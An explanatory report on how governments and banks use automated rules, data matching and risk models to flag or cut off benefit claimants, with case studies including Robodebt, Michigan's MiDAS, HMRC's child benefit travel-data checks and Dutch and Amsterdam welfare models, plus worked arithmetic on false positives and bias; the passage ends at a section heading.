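# Automated Enforcement of Access to Money and Benefits, and the Risk of Lock-in

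## What is automated enforcement of access to money, and how does it work?

In automated enforcement of access to money, governments, banks and payment firms use software to find people who may be receiving a payment or using an account when they should not, and sometimes to stop the money. An organisation that can grant or refuse access is a gatekeeper. A cutoff is any loss of access that software carries out or prompts, from a paused benefit to a closed bank account. Much of this software only produces a flag, which is a signal that someone should check or act on a case. What happens to the person depends on what the gatekeeper has set up to follow a flag.

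Gatekeepers run such checks because they pay out large sums wrongly and have too many cases to examine by hand. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in 2025-26, or 3.2% of benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Suspected fraud accounted for £6.8 billion of this, and mistakes by claimants and officials for the rest. US federal agencies estimated their improper payments for fiscal 2025 at $186 billion, according to *Payment Integrity* (2026) by GAO, Congress's auditor. Banks are also legally required to check their customers for money laundering.

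### Kinds of software and kinds of cutoff

The simplest software applies a fixed rule, a test that somebody wrote down in advance, for instance whether a claimant's savings exceed £16,000.

Data matching compares records that offices hold for different purposes, such as a tax office's record of wages and the wages a claimant reported, and picks out people whose entitlement looks doubtful. It goes wrong when two records do not describe the same person or the same period. Ordinary data entry can cause problems. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that staff at a DWP service centre could enter an address in several formats, which made it harder to match a claimant's records.

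A risk score is a number from a statistical model, fitted to past cases, that is used to rank people by how likely their case is to have a problem. Someone has to choose how high a score must be for a case to be flagged. Since May 2022 DWP has run one such model on requests for advances of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people. It is now testing an AI model to pick existing claims for review, with staff making all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department said in a written answer of October 2026, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" is important because the advances model sends its cases to a caseworker.

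Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest kind of software used in this process. They can read a landlord's letter or a claimant's typed explanation, which older software mostly could not. They can also draft the summary a caseworker sees or the letter a claimant receives, though a summary can be fluent and still be wrong. A language model can therefore be used at several steps in the process, while a rule or a score is usually used at one.

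Cutoffs harm people in different ways. A suspension pauses payment immediately but leaves the claim open, and a caseworker can undo it quickly. A cancellation ends the claim, so the person has to get it reinstated or apply again. A debt is a demand to repay money already paid out, and it can arrive years later, when the payslips that would disprove it are gone. Freezing or closing a bank account can block wages and savings as well as the benefit.

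### One case, from data to correction

The UK's Eligibility Verification Measure, a check of bank data under a 2025 Act, is a useful example because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published the procedure. The measure covers accounts already receiving benefits and is at an early stage. In a written answer to the UK Parliament on 9 November 2026, DWP described it as in a "test-and-learn phase". The same day, Lynch (2026), in *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*, reported that the government had dropped a different plan, which would have let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit.

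Suppose a woman on Universal Credit has £17,000 in her bank account, £12,000 of which she holds in trust for her brother. Her own £5,000 is below the £6,000 at which savings begin to reduce the benefit, so she is entitled to all the payments she receives.

Automated enforcement starts with data. Under DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), the department sends a bank a notice that sets out criteria and may not name any claimant. The bank therefore has to search all accounts that receive the benefit and other accounts held by the same people. It returns names, dates of birth, account numbers and how each account met the criteria, but the law forbids it to send transaction data. Software can do all of this, and the number of accounts makes it almost necessary.

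The next step is to apply a rule or model. DWP's example is a fixed rule that picks out accounts holding more than £16,000, the upper capital limit for Universal Credit. The woman's account holds more than that, but her bank cannot tell from the balance that most of the money is her brother's.

DWP then matches the account holder to a claimant in its own records, which software can also do. This should exclude people such as landlords who receive a tenant's benefit into a personal account. The woman matches a claimant record, so she now has a flag against her, but no decision has been made yet. The department has committed not to decide entitlement automatically on bank data alone, and before suspending payment it must consider all the relevant information it holds, such as the savings she declared.

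The default action is what happens to the money while the question is open. Sullivan's *Benefits and banks*, a guide for welfare advisers from the charity Child Poverty Action Group, sets out two legal routes. DWP can suspend payment in certain circumstances, or it can ask the claimant for information and suspend payment if they fail to supply it. Nobody outside the department knows which route it will favour. Software could easily apply either one without human involvement. Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE (2025), two campaign groups, describe an amendment to the Act meant to prevent this by requiring a human to be involved in any decision to change a benefit.

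The woman then has to find out. DWP does not tell account holders each time a bank reports them. It contacts them when it needs something, and it aims to start within about a month. It is easy to automate writing and sending the notice, but harder to make sure that she receives it, understands it and knows what evidence would settle the matter.

Human review is a check by a member of staff, before or after the cutoff. Software can assemble the file and a language model can summarise it, but if the file lacks a relevant fact, someone has to talk to the person affected. That contact is often hard to get. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) examines the phone line on which applicants for food aid in Missouri had to complete an interview. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and nearly half of all denials were procedural, mostly for missed interviews.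 Those applicants were denied by default, without anyone having found them ineligible.

If DWP decides that the woman's entitlement has ended, she can ask it to reconsider and then appeal. She can't appeal if it only suspends payment, but she can plead hardship or apply for judicial review, in which a court decides whether the suspension was lawful. Software can sort appeals and draft replies to them, but an appeal adds little protection if the same system answers it from the same data.

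Correction, the last step, means restarting payment, paying what she missed, cancelling any debt and repairing the record. A bank may have to report at intervals for up to a year under a single notice, so if nobody notes the trust on her file, she could be flagged again over the same £17,000. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists winning without anything changing as one of the ways a challenge can fail. Software can apply a correction across every linked system if someone has built it to do so. One person's successful appeal still leaves the rule in place for everyone else, which is part of how a faulty system can move towards lock-in, where the people living under it can no longer change it by ordinary means.

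A bank that polices its own customers follows similar steps. When it suspects crime, it files a confidential suspicious activity report with the authorities, and it is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. Any notice it gives the customer may therefore contain almost no information.

### How many flags are wrong

The woman with the trust is a false positive, someone a check flags or a gatekeeper cuts off even though they are entitled or innocent. The quality of the check is only one of the things that determine how common false positives are.

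Suppose 2% of 1,000,000 claimants are ineligible, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The check correctly flags 18,000 of the 20,000 ineligible claimants and wrongly flags 49,000 of the 980,000 eligible ones. Its precision, the share of flagged people who really are ineligible, is 18,000 out of 67,000, or about 27%. Nearly three in four flags are wrong, even though the check classifies almost 95% of all claimants correctly, because eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags.

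Changing one number at a time shows what drives the result:

| Ineligible claimants | Wrong-flag rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 20% | 5% | 180,000 | 40,000 | 82% |

Cutting the wrong-flag rate from 5% to 1% raises precision to about 65% but still leaves 9,800 entitled people flagged. The last row applies the original check to a group in which ineligibility is ten times as common. Because precision depends on how common ineligibility is, a check that performs well on a suspicious subset can do badly on the whole population, and a buyer can learn very little from a vendor's claim of "95% accurate".

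Real figures are scarce, but the National Audit Office has reported results from DWP's Targeted Case Review, in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims that the department considers at risk of being incorrect. In 2024-25, staff found 20% of the claims they reviewed to be incorrect, fewer than DWP had expected, so about four in five were correct. The 20% includes honest mistakes as well as fraud, so it does not measure how much fraud the programme found. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect the programme to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

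### Whether payment stops before or after the person can answer

Whether a wrong flag costs someone money depends mostly on whether payment stops before or after the person has had a chance to answer. That choice is about procedure and has little to do with software.

If each claimant in the first row of the table receives £100 a week and a review takes four weeks, stopping payment at the flag withholds £19.6 million from 49,000 people who were owed it. Continuing payment until the review is over gives £7.2 million to 18,000 people who were not owed it. At a wrong-flag rate of 1%, the amount wrongly withheld falls to about £3.9 million, which is less than the £7.2 million wrongly paid. So, at least in monetary terms, the case for stopping payment before review gets stronger as precision rises.

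One argument for stopping payments early is that recovering money is slow and often fails, which is why the National Audit Office considers prevention more effective than detection. Another is that a gatekeeper can repay a wrongly suspended claimant in full. But repayment does not undo an eviction, and a person on a low income may have nothing to live on for those four weeks. Stopping payments first also shifts the urgency from the agency to the claimant, who suffers almost all the harm from delays caused by the agency's backlog.

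In 1988, the US Congress required agencies to verify many computer matches independently and give at least 30 days' notice before they cut or stopped a benefit, as GAO (1991) summarised the law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) applied these requirements to food aid. In one exception, the Social Security Administration (1997) told its staff that they could skip verification for some basic data about federal benefits. A stronger protection is continued payment pending appeal, which means that payments continue until someone has decided the challenge.

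British claimants have fewer protections at this stage. When DWP's model for advances refers a case, it pauses the payment until a caseworker responds, and claimants cannot appeal a suspension. Sullivan writes that Child Poverty Action Group regularly hears of benefits suspended for long periods. These reports come from advisers, so they show that long suspensions happen but not how often.

### Why failures of simple software bear on AI

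Several of the most famous failures in this field involved no machine learning. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts against benefit recipients by averaging their yearly income, used data matching and arithmetic. In the American case *Barry v. Lyon*, which Daw and colleagues discuss, an automated match in effect added a condition for food aid that federal law did not contain. It would be a mistake to class these cases as AI failures or to dismiss them as old technology.

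A machine-learning model replaces only the step that turns data into a flag. If payment stops as soon as someone is flagged, the letter goes to an old address, and nobody answers the phone, a better model will harm fewer people but in the same way. With or without machine learning, these programs can repeat one mistake across a whole caseload before the first appeal reaches a hearing.

Mistakes are harder to find in a risk score than in the older cases, where anyone could read the rules. In *Barry v. Lyon* a lawyer could state the faulty condition in a sentence, and the remedy was to remove the match. No person writes the conditions inside a risk score, and someone who learns that her score was 0.73 (Stewart's example) cannot check the number or test what would have changed it.

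## How do fixed rules and data matching cut off people who are entitled?

Three large schemes that relied on fixed rules and data matching wrongly billed or cut off many thousands of people. Court records and official reviews show what went wrong in each. Australia's Robodebt spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to determine that claimants had committed fraud. The UK's tax authority stopped child benefit for families when it found no return flight to match their flight out of the country. All three schemes also flagged people who had been overpaid, so it took time to establish how many flags were wrong, and the published figures often disagree.

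### Robodebt: a year's income spread evenly

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated debt recovery process to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The Federal Court of Australia described the method, known as income averaging, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The department took a person's income from tax office records and divided it evenly across the fortnights in the period. It compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight and treated any shortfall as a possible overpayment.

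Benefit law required the department to use people's actual earnings in each fortnight. An average gives the same result only if pay is steady, and many people claim benefits because their pay varies. The judge who approved a first settlement in 2021 said this should have been "obvious" to the government, according to The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter': Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021).

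Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, loses his job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging his income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (an illustrative rate, simpler than the real rules), the system calculates a debt of A$6,500, even though he owes nothing.

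The table compares him with two other people who also earned A$26,000 in the year and spent 13 fortnights on benefits.

| Person | Earned while on benefits | Declared while on benefits | Debt by averaging | True debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked first, then claimed | A$0 | A$0 | A$6,500 | A$0 |
| Earned A$1,000 every fortnight | A$13,000 | A$13,000 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Earned everything while claiming and hid it | A$26,000 | A$0 | A$6,500 | A$13,000 |

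The calculated debt is 0.5 × (kY/26 − D), where Y is yearly income, k is the number of fortnights on benefits and D is the total income declared in those fortnights. The formula leaves out what the person actually earned while on benefits, so the debt can be false even when the tax office's figure is accurate. Someone who declared their income honestly gets the same bill as someone who under-reported it if Y, k and D are the same for both.

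A discrepancy of this kind could have been a reasonable ground for checking further. The department instead left the checking to the recipient, and if they did not supply enough information to explain the discrepancy, it determined that they owed a debt. Recipients therefore had to disprove the debt, although whoever claims a debt would normally have to prove it. The man in the example would have needed payslips showing when he earned the money.

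People who sent in their real figures could have their entitlement recalculated from them, and the court did not class any resulting debts as Robodebts. Averaging therefore mainly harmed people who did not answer or could not find the documents. The department collected the money by deducting it from later benefits, taking tax refunds and recovering money from bank accounts.

The court said the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each. It kept the scheme going after tribunals had rejected averaging, and has admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on that method. The class action had more members, 648,000, partly because it included people whose debts were based on income figures they had supplied themselves.

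The government refunded or zeroed debts, and the 2021 settlement added about A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest. A royal commission then uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and two class members sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a new settlement, with A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier payments and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. According to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation after A$35 million goes to the firm that funded the litigation.

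Eligible claimants from whom the government recovered money can take A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who never paid can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individually assessed claims are expected to begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

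### MiDAS: a wage mismatch treated as fraud

Robodebt miscalculated people's earnings, but the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further and made findings about their intent. The state's unemployment agency launched the US$47 million system in October 2013. Until August 2015, MiDAS could take a case from the first discrepancy to the seizure of a tax refund without human review.

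The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, in a case that five claimants brought against two of the state's contractors. The system ran on "logic trees", which are fixed sequences of if-then rules, and the court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When MiDAS found a mismatch between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a person had claimed, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used paper.

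If no answer arrived in time, the rules classified the claimant as having knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant also indicated she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS then sent notices ending any current benefit and demanding the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, MiDAS intercepted her tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

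The program was flawed because it could not assess intent, which fraud requires. A wage mismatch can suggest that someone was overpaid, but it doesn't show whether they lied, they misread a form, or their employer filed paperwork late.

The agency also made claimants less likely to reply. Its new questionnaire left out the facts behind the accusation and did not warn claimants that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud. Its consultants, a firm called CSG, had advised it to state on the form what the employer had reported and how much money was at stake, and to have an examiner review the system's proposed decisions. But CSG had also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud and to offer fewer answers that led to a finding of innocence.

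Many of the questionnaires concerned old claims, and MiDAS reviewed cases from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five claimants, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, but by then she had stopped reading the agency's messages. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded US$7,095 in benefits and four times as much, US$28,380, in penalties. (These add up to US$35,475, although the court's opinion gives the total as US$34,475.) Her case was not fully automated, because an examiner had opened it, but staff applied the same logic trees as the software. Another claimant had moved before the questionnaires reached her old address. MiDAS took almost US$6,000 from her tax refunds and wages.

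Michigan also used a form of income averaging. CSG recommended that the agency prorate earnings when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. Employers reported wages by the quarter while people claimed benefits by the week, so spreading a quarter's wages across its weeks could place money earned before a layoff in the weeks after it. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a summary of an earlier appeal in the same litigation, attributes many false positives to these income-spreading rules.

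How often MiDAS was wrong depends on which cases are counted. In February 2016 the state's Auditor General reported that judges had upheld the agency in only 8% of the fraud cases that reached them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% were not fully upheld, but people with a strong case may be more likely to appeal, so this rate can't be applied to cases that were not appealed.

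The better-known figure of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, comes from the agency's review of some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged as fraud. The final count, published in August 2017 in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had been involved. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

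*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) repeats the common summary that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people and had an error rate of 93%. The final review supports neither number exactly, because it counted cases, of which one person could have several, and found an error rate of 85% for the fully automated findings.

A reversed fraud finding also does not mean that the person was entitled to all the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended fraud. The agency had an interest in saying this, but its explanation fits the design of the system. For those people, the penalty and the accusation were unjust. In other cases, the wages turned out not to be from the weeks claimed, so there may have been no overpayment.

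The agency began refunding US$20.8 million in 2017. In January 2024 a state court approved a separate settlement of US$20 million for about 3,000 people, which Carr says was meant to address the later consequences of the accusations. People had lost their homes to foreclosure, had their cars repossessed and gone bankrupt. Some still failed credit checks years later. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies found by a computer.

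### UK child benefit: a missing return flight

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years after the family emigrates. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC searched Home Office travel records for these families.

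The records come mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure. They show that someone intended to fly, so they can still list a person who cancelled or missed the flight. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not prove where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024, using a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. After a few basic exclusions, 4,183 matches remained. Experienced staff checked these against payroll records and removed 527 people who still seemed to be employed in the UK. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the other 3,656, asked them for evidence, and eventually found 2,245 of them ineligible.

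The pilot therefore stopped payments to 1,411 entitled families, 39% of those it suspended. HMRC still considered it a success because 61% of the pilot's enquiries found an ineligible claim, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. HMRC took this as support for suspending payments first, and projected savings of £14 for every £1 spent.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, the procedure changed in several ways:

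| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period searched for absences | 12 months | 5 years |
| Payroll check | Before suspension | After suspension |
| Questions on the form | 14 | 73 for travel to the European Economic Area, 18 for other travel |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Payments suspended at the start | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Matches found ineligible | 54% | 38% |
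| Matches found eligible or removed by payroll check | 46% | 59% |

HMRC moved the payroll check because the experienced compliance staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. Operational and policy staff agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025, without formally assessing the risk.

Nobody planned the extension of the search period from 12 months to five years. HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because matches were arriving at about the same rate as in the pilot. The longer period made it more likely that a match would concern an absence from before the child was born.

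The data failed in ordinary situations. Some parents had flown out and come home by ferry or train, which the flight records did not cover, and others had never left. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes a family that had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 and cancelled it because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter about the trip arrived two years later.

People in Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across an open border, leaving no record of their return. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there, and 744 (90%) proved to be eligible.

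HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not an automated system, decided to suspend payments. But with the payroll check gone, those staff had little information beyond the travel match, so software still prompted these cutoffs.

Moving the payroll check explains why so many more entitled families lost payments, but not the whole fall from 54% to 38%. The National Audit Office calculated both percentages from all the matches investigated, including the people the payroll check removed in each stage, so the timing of the check should make little difference to either figure. HMRC attributes the drop to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably made it easier for some ineligible people to keep their benefit. The payroll check HMRC eventually restored was also less strict than the pilot's, and the five-year search may also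 have produced worse matches. The figures do not show how much each of these contributed.

#### How many families lost payments wrongly

Published counts range from just over 3,600 to more than 17,000. They come from different dates, and some leave people out.

| Date of figures | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 3,600 | Payments reinstated so far |
| January 2026 | 17,048 | Payments reported as reinstated, a figure HMRC later corrected |
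| March 2026 | About 13,700 | Claimants found eligible, after correction |
| April 2026 | 8,829 | Confirmed eligible, without those cleared by payroll check |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | Confirmed eligible, plus 5,327 cleared by payroll check |
| July 2026 | About 14,400 | Confirmed eligible, with about 100 cases still open |

The first figure, from Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, was an early one. The second, from Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, amounts to 71% of the suspended claims. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that HMRC revised that share to about 60% two months later, saying it had underestimated how many claims were ineligible.

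The National Audit Office stated in a press notice that "over 8000" eligible claimants had their payments suspended. This figure seems to come from the low count for April, which leaves out the 5,327 people whose payments HMRC also suspended but whom the payroll check later cleared.

The best current figures come from a letter to Parliament by HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026). By 27 July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and about 9,300 as ineligible. Roughly six in ten of the families it suspended were therefore entitled to the money. A few of them may have been confirmed only because the checks were looser, and a few appeals could still raise the eligible total.

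#### Savings, compensation and the redesign

HMRC estimates gross savings of £60 million from the first rollout, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. It's estimated that about 9,500 claims were ineligible, so the savings average roughly £6,300 per ineligible claim. At £27.05 a week for one child, that equals about four and a half years of payments, so the estimate presumably includes payments HMRC would otherwise have made in later years. The original forecast was £366 million over five years, but Marks now expects the savings to be lower.

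Entitled families got their missed payments back. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average, though it had settled 76% of the eligible claims by mid-November 2025. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC points to this low total and to a low level of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience. The small sum is weak evidence that the suspensions did little harm, because compensation was available only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants during the rollout.

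Within two to four weeks of the problem becoming visible, HMRC had brought back a payroll check, begun restoring payments automatically and stopped opening new enquiries. In the second rollout, which started in March 2026, HMRC now checks payroll records first and gives families a month to reply before it suspends payment. If they do not reply, it suspends payment and allows another month before deciding whether to end the claim. It also uses ferry and rail records, excludes people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland, and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four.

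By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claims ineligible. So perhaps half the flags are still wrong, although that share could change considerably as more cases close. A wrong flag now does a family much less harm, because families who answer in time keep their payments throughout. The payroll check does not cover self-employed people. HMRC is considering a longer search period to recover some of the lost savings, with safeguards against flagging absences from before the claim began.

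### A proxy treated as proof, and silence treated as guilt

Each scheme used an easily obtained record as a proxy for a fact that was harder to establish. One treated average income as income in a particular fortnight, another treated a wage mismatch as proof of intent, and a third treated a booked flight as emigration. Agencies can reasonably use a proxy to decide which cases to examine, and the travel data did reveal thousands of ineligible claims. The problems began when the agencies acted on the proxy before looking for the fact itself, then left claimants to produce the missing evidence.

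They also had to decide how to interpret a failure to reply. Silence can be informative, since a family that has moved to Spain is less likely to answer a letter sent to its old address in Leeds. In Michigan it was weak evidence of fraud, because people who had made honest mistakes were not obviously more likely to answer than people who had lied. Under Robodebt it was no evidence of which fortnight a person had earned the money in.

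Even when failing to reply is good evidence that a family has emigrated, stopping benefits on that basis still cuts off some entitled families. Suppose HMRC flags 1,000 families and half of them have emigrated. If 90% of the emigrants and 20% of the families still in the UK fail to reply, 550 families don't reply, and 100 of them are entitled to the benefit. Ending all 550 claims would be right about 82% of the time but would cut off those 100 families.

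Now suppose a longer form doubles the share of entitled families who do not reply, to 40%. The agency then ends 650 claims instead of 550. If it counts every family that does not reply as ineligible, its success rate appears to rise from 55% to 65%, although half the families have emigrated in both cases. A more burdensome procedure can therefore make a check look more accurate while harming more people.

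Some of HMRC's figures may contain this error. In January 2026 it still had 5,600 open cases in which claimants had not responded, and it deemed those claimants to have left the country. The number of claims it classed as ineligible rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, so a large share of these were probably claims where the claimant had not responded. The total had fallen to 9,300 by July as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence. In the pilot, according to The Detail, claimants overturned around 14% of ineligibility decisions.

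## How do AI models choose whom to investigate, and does human review catch their errors?

A model that ranks claimants by risk learns from earlier investigations, so its scores partly reflect whom officials used to suspect and what they counted as a problem. Agencies usually answer this criticism by saying that a staff member makes the final decision. Few agencies have measured how much this protects people, which depends on what the reviewer knows, has time to do and is free to decide.

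### What a model learns from past investigations

To build a risk score, developers label old cases, for example as "correct" or "incorrect", and add facts the agency held before anyone investigated, such as the claimant's assets. A learning algorithm finds the combination of facts that best separates the two groups and uses it to give each new case a score.

The training data has labels only for people whom investigators have checked. Suppose two districts have 10,000 claimants each, and 5% of the claims in each are wrong. Investigators have checked 2,000 random claimants in the first district, finding 100 wrong claims, and 500 in the second, finding 25. If the developers treat every unchecked claim as correct, wrong claims will look four times as common in the first district, and the model will keep sending investigators back there.

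Leaving out the unchecked people solves the problem in this example, because 5% of the checked claims were wrong in both districts. But real investigators rarely choose whom to check at random. If they went to the second district only after tip-offs, they would find a high share of wrong claims among the few people they checked, and the model would overestimate the risk of everyone else there. The model can therefore be biased against a group that officials watched closely or one they mostly ignored. Unfair labels are a separate problem. If officials checked one group's papers more closely, the model will learn that this group makes more mistakes.

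New investigations then supply new labels, which can reinforce the original pattern. The best protection is to keep checking some people at random. DWP does this with its model for Universal Credit advances, which learns from the outcomes of staff reviews. According to the National Audit Office, the department sends caseworkers both high-scoring requests and requests from a control group.

A model's training cases can be unrepresentative. Amsterdam trained Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

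That imbalance changes what a score means. Smart Check flagged any application scoring above 0.56. In a training set where half the cases are problems, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56% chance of a problem. If only 7% of real applications are problems, and applications with and without problems otherwise look the same as they did in training, the same score means a chance of about 9%. A city that kept the old threshold would investigate far too many people.

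Officials can also build a group characteristic into a model deliberately. The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a self-learning model to choose applications for manual checks. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials who received high-scoring applications got no explanation of the scores.

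Under the repayment rules, a wrong suspicion could ruin a family financially. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and could not document €300 of its own payments could owe all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

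The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. This figure is not a count of the model's false positives, because the authority also investigated all the clients of certain childcare agencies together, which required no risk score.

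### Measuring wrong flags in different groups

The usual test for bias is the false-positive rate, which is the share of people the model flagged among those whose cases were in order. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for Amsterdam's first model and found a rate of 25.86% for Dutch applicants and 43.88% for non-Dutch applicants.

Other measures divide the same number of wrong flags by a different total. The table converts the published percentages into numbers per 1,000 applicants in each group.

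| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that needed no investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Flagged by the model | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applications in order | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

An agency could truthfully publish any of three results about wrong flags. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and 70% more likely when only applications that were in order are counted. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong.

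Amsterdam chose to equalise the first of the three measures, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A model generally cannot equalise all three when problems are more common in one group than in another. In the data behind the table, 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch ones were labelled as deserving investigation. If a model flagged half of the problem applications and 30% of the others in both groups, about 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 29% for non-Dutch applicants. City staff made the judgments behind these labels, so any prejudice in them would affect the test as well as the model.

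Few national agencies publish results of this kind. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. According to the Pulitzer Center story, by June 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminated against disabled people and people on low incomes.

In its published assessment of its advances model for 2024-25, DWP compared how often the model referred people in each group with how often caseworkers confirmed fraud in those referrals. It found that the model referred too many people aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals. This comparison is closest to the last row of the Amsterdam table, so it cannot show whether an honest foreign applicant was more likely to be referred than an honest British one.

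DWP could test only age among the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questionnaire about the others. It also had data on nationality and tested that, although the law does not list nationality as a characteristic in its own right.

DWP also found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection, and decided to keep using it. Most of the model's flags could still be wrong if fraud is rare. For example, if 2% of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, about 6% of flagged requests would be. The department's most senior official told Parliament in a letter that it has no programme of random checks to measure the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000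 requests that the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million.

A wrong referral in this system usually does limited harm. The median delay was one day compared with requests the department approved automatically, though the claimant also had to find extra evidence. A day matters to someone who needs an advance to buy food, but families in the child benefit scheme waited weeks or months.

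### Amsterdam's attempt to remove the bias

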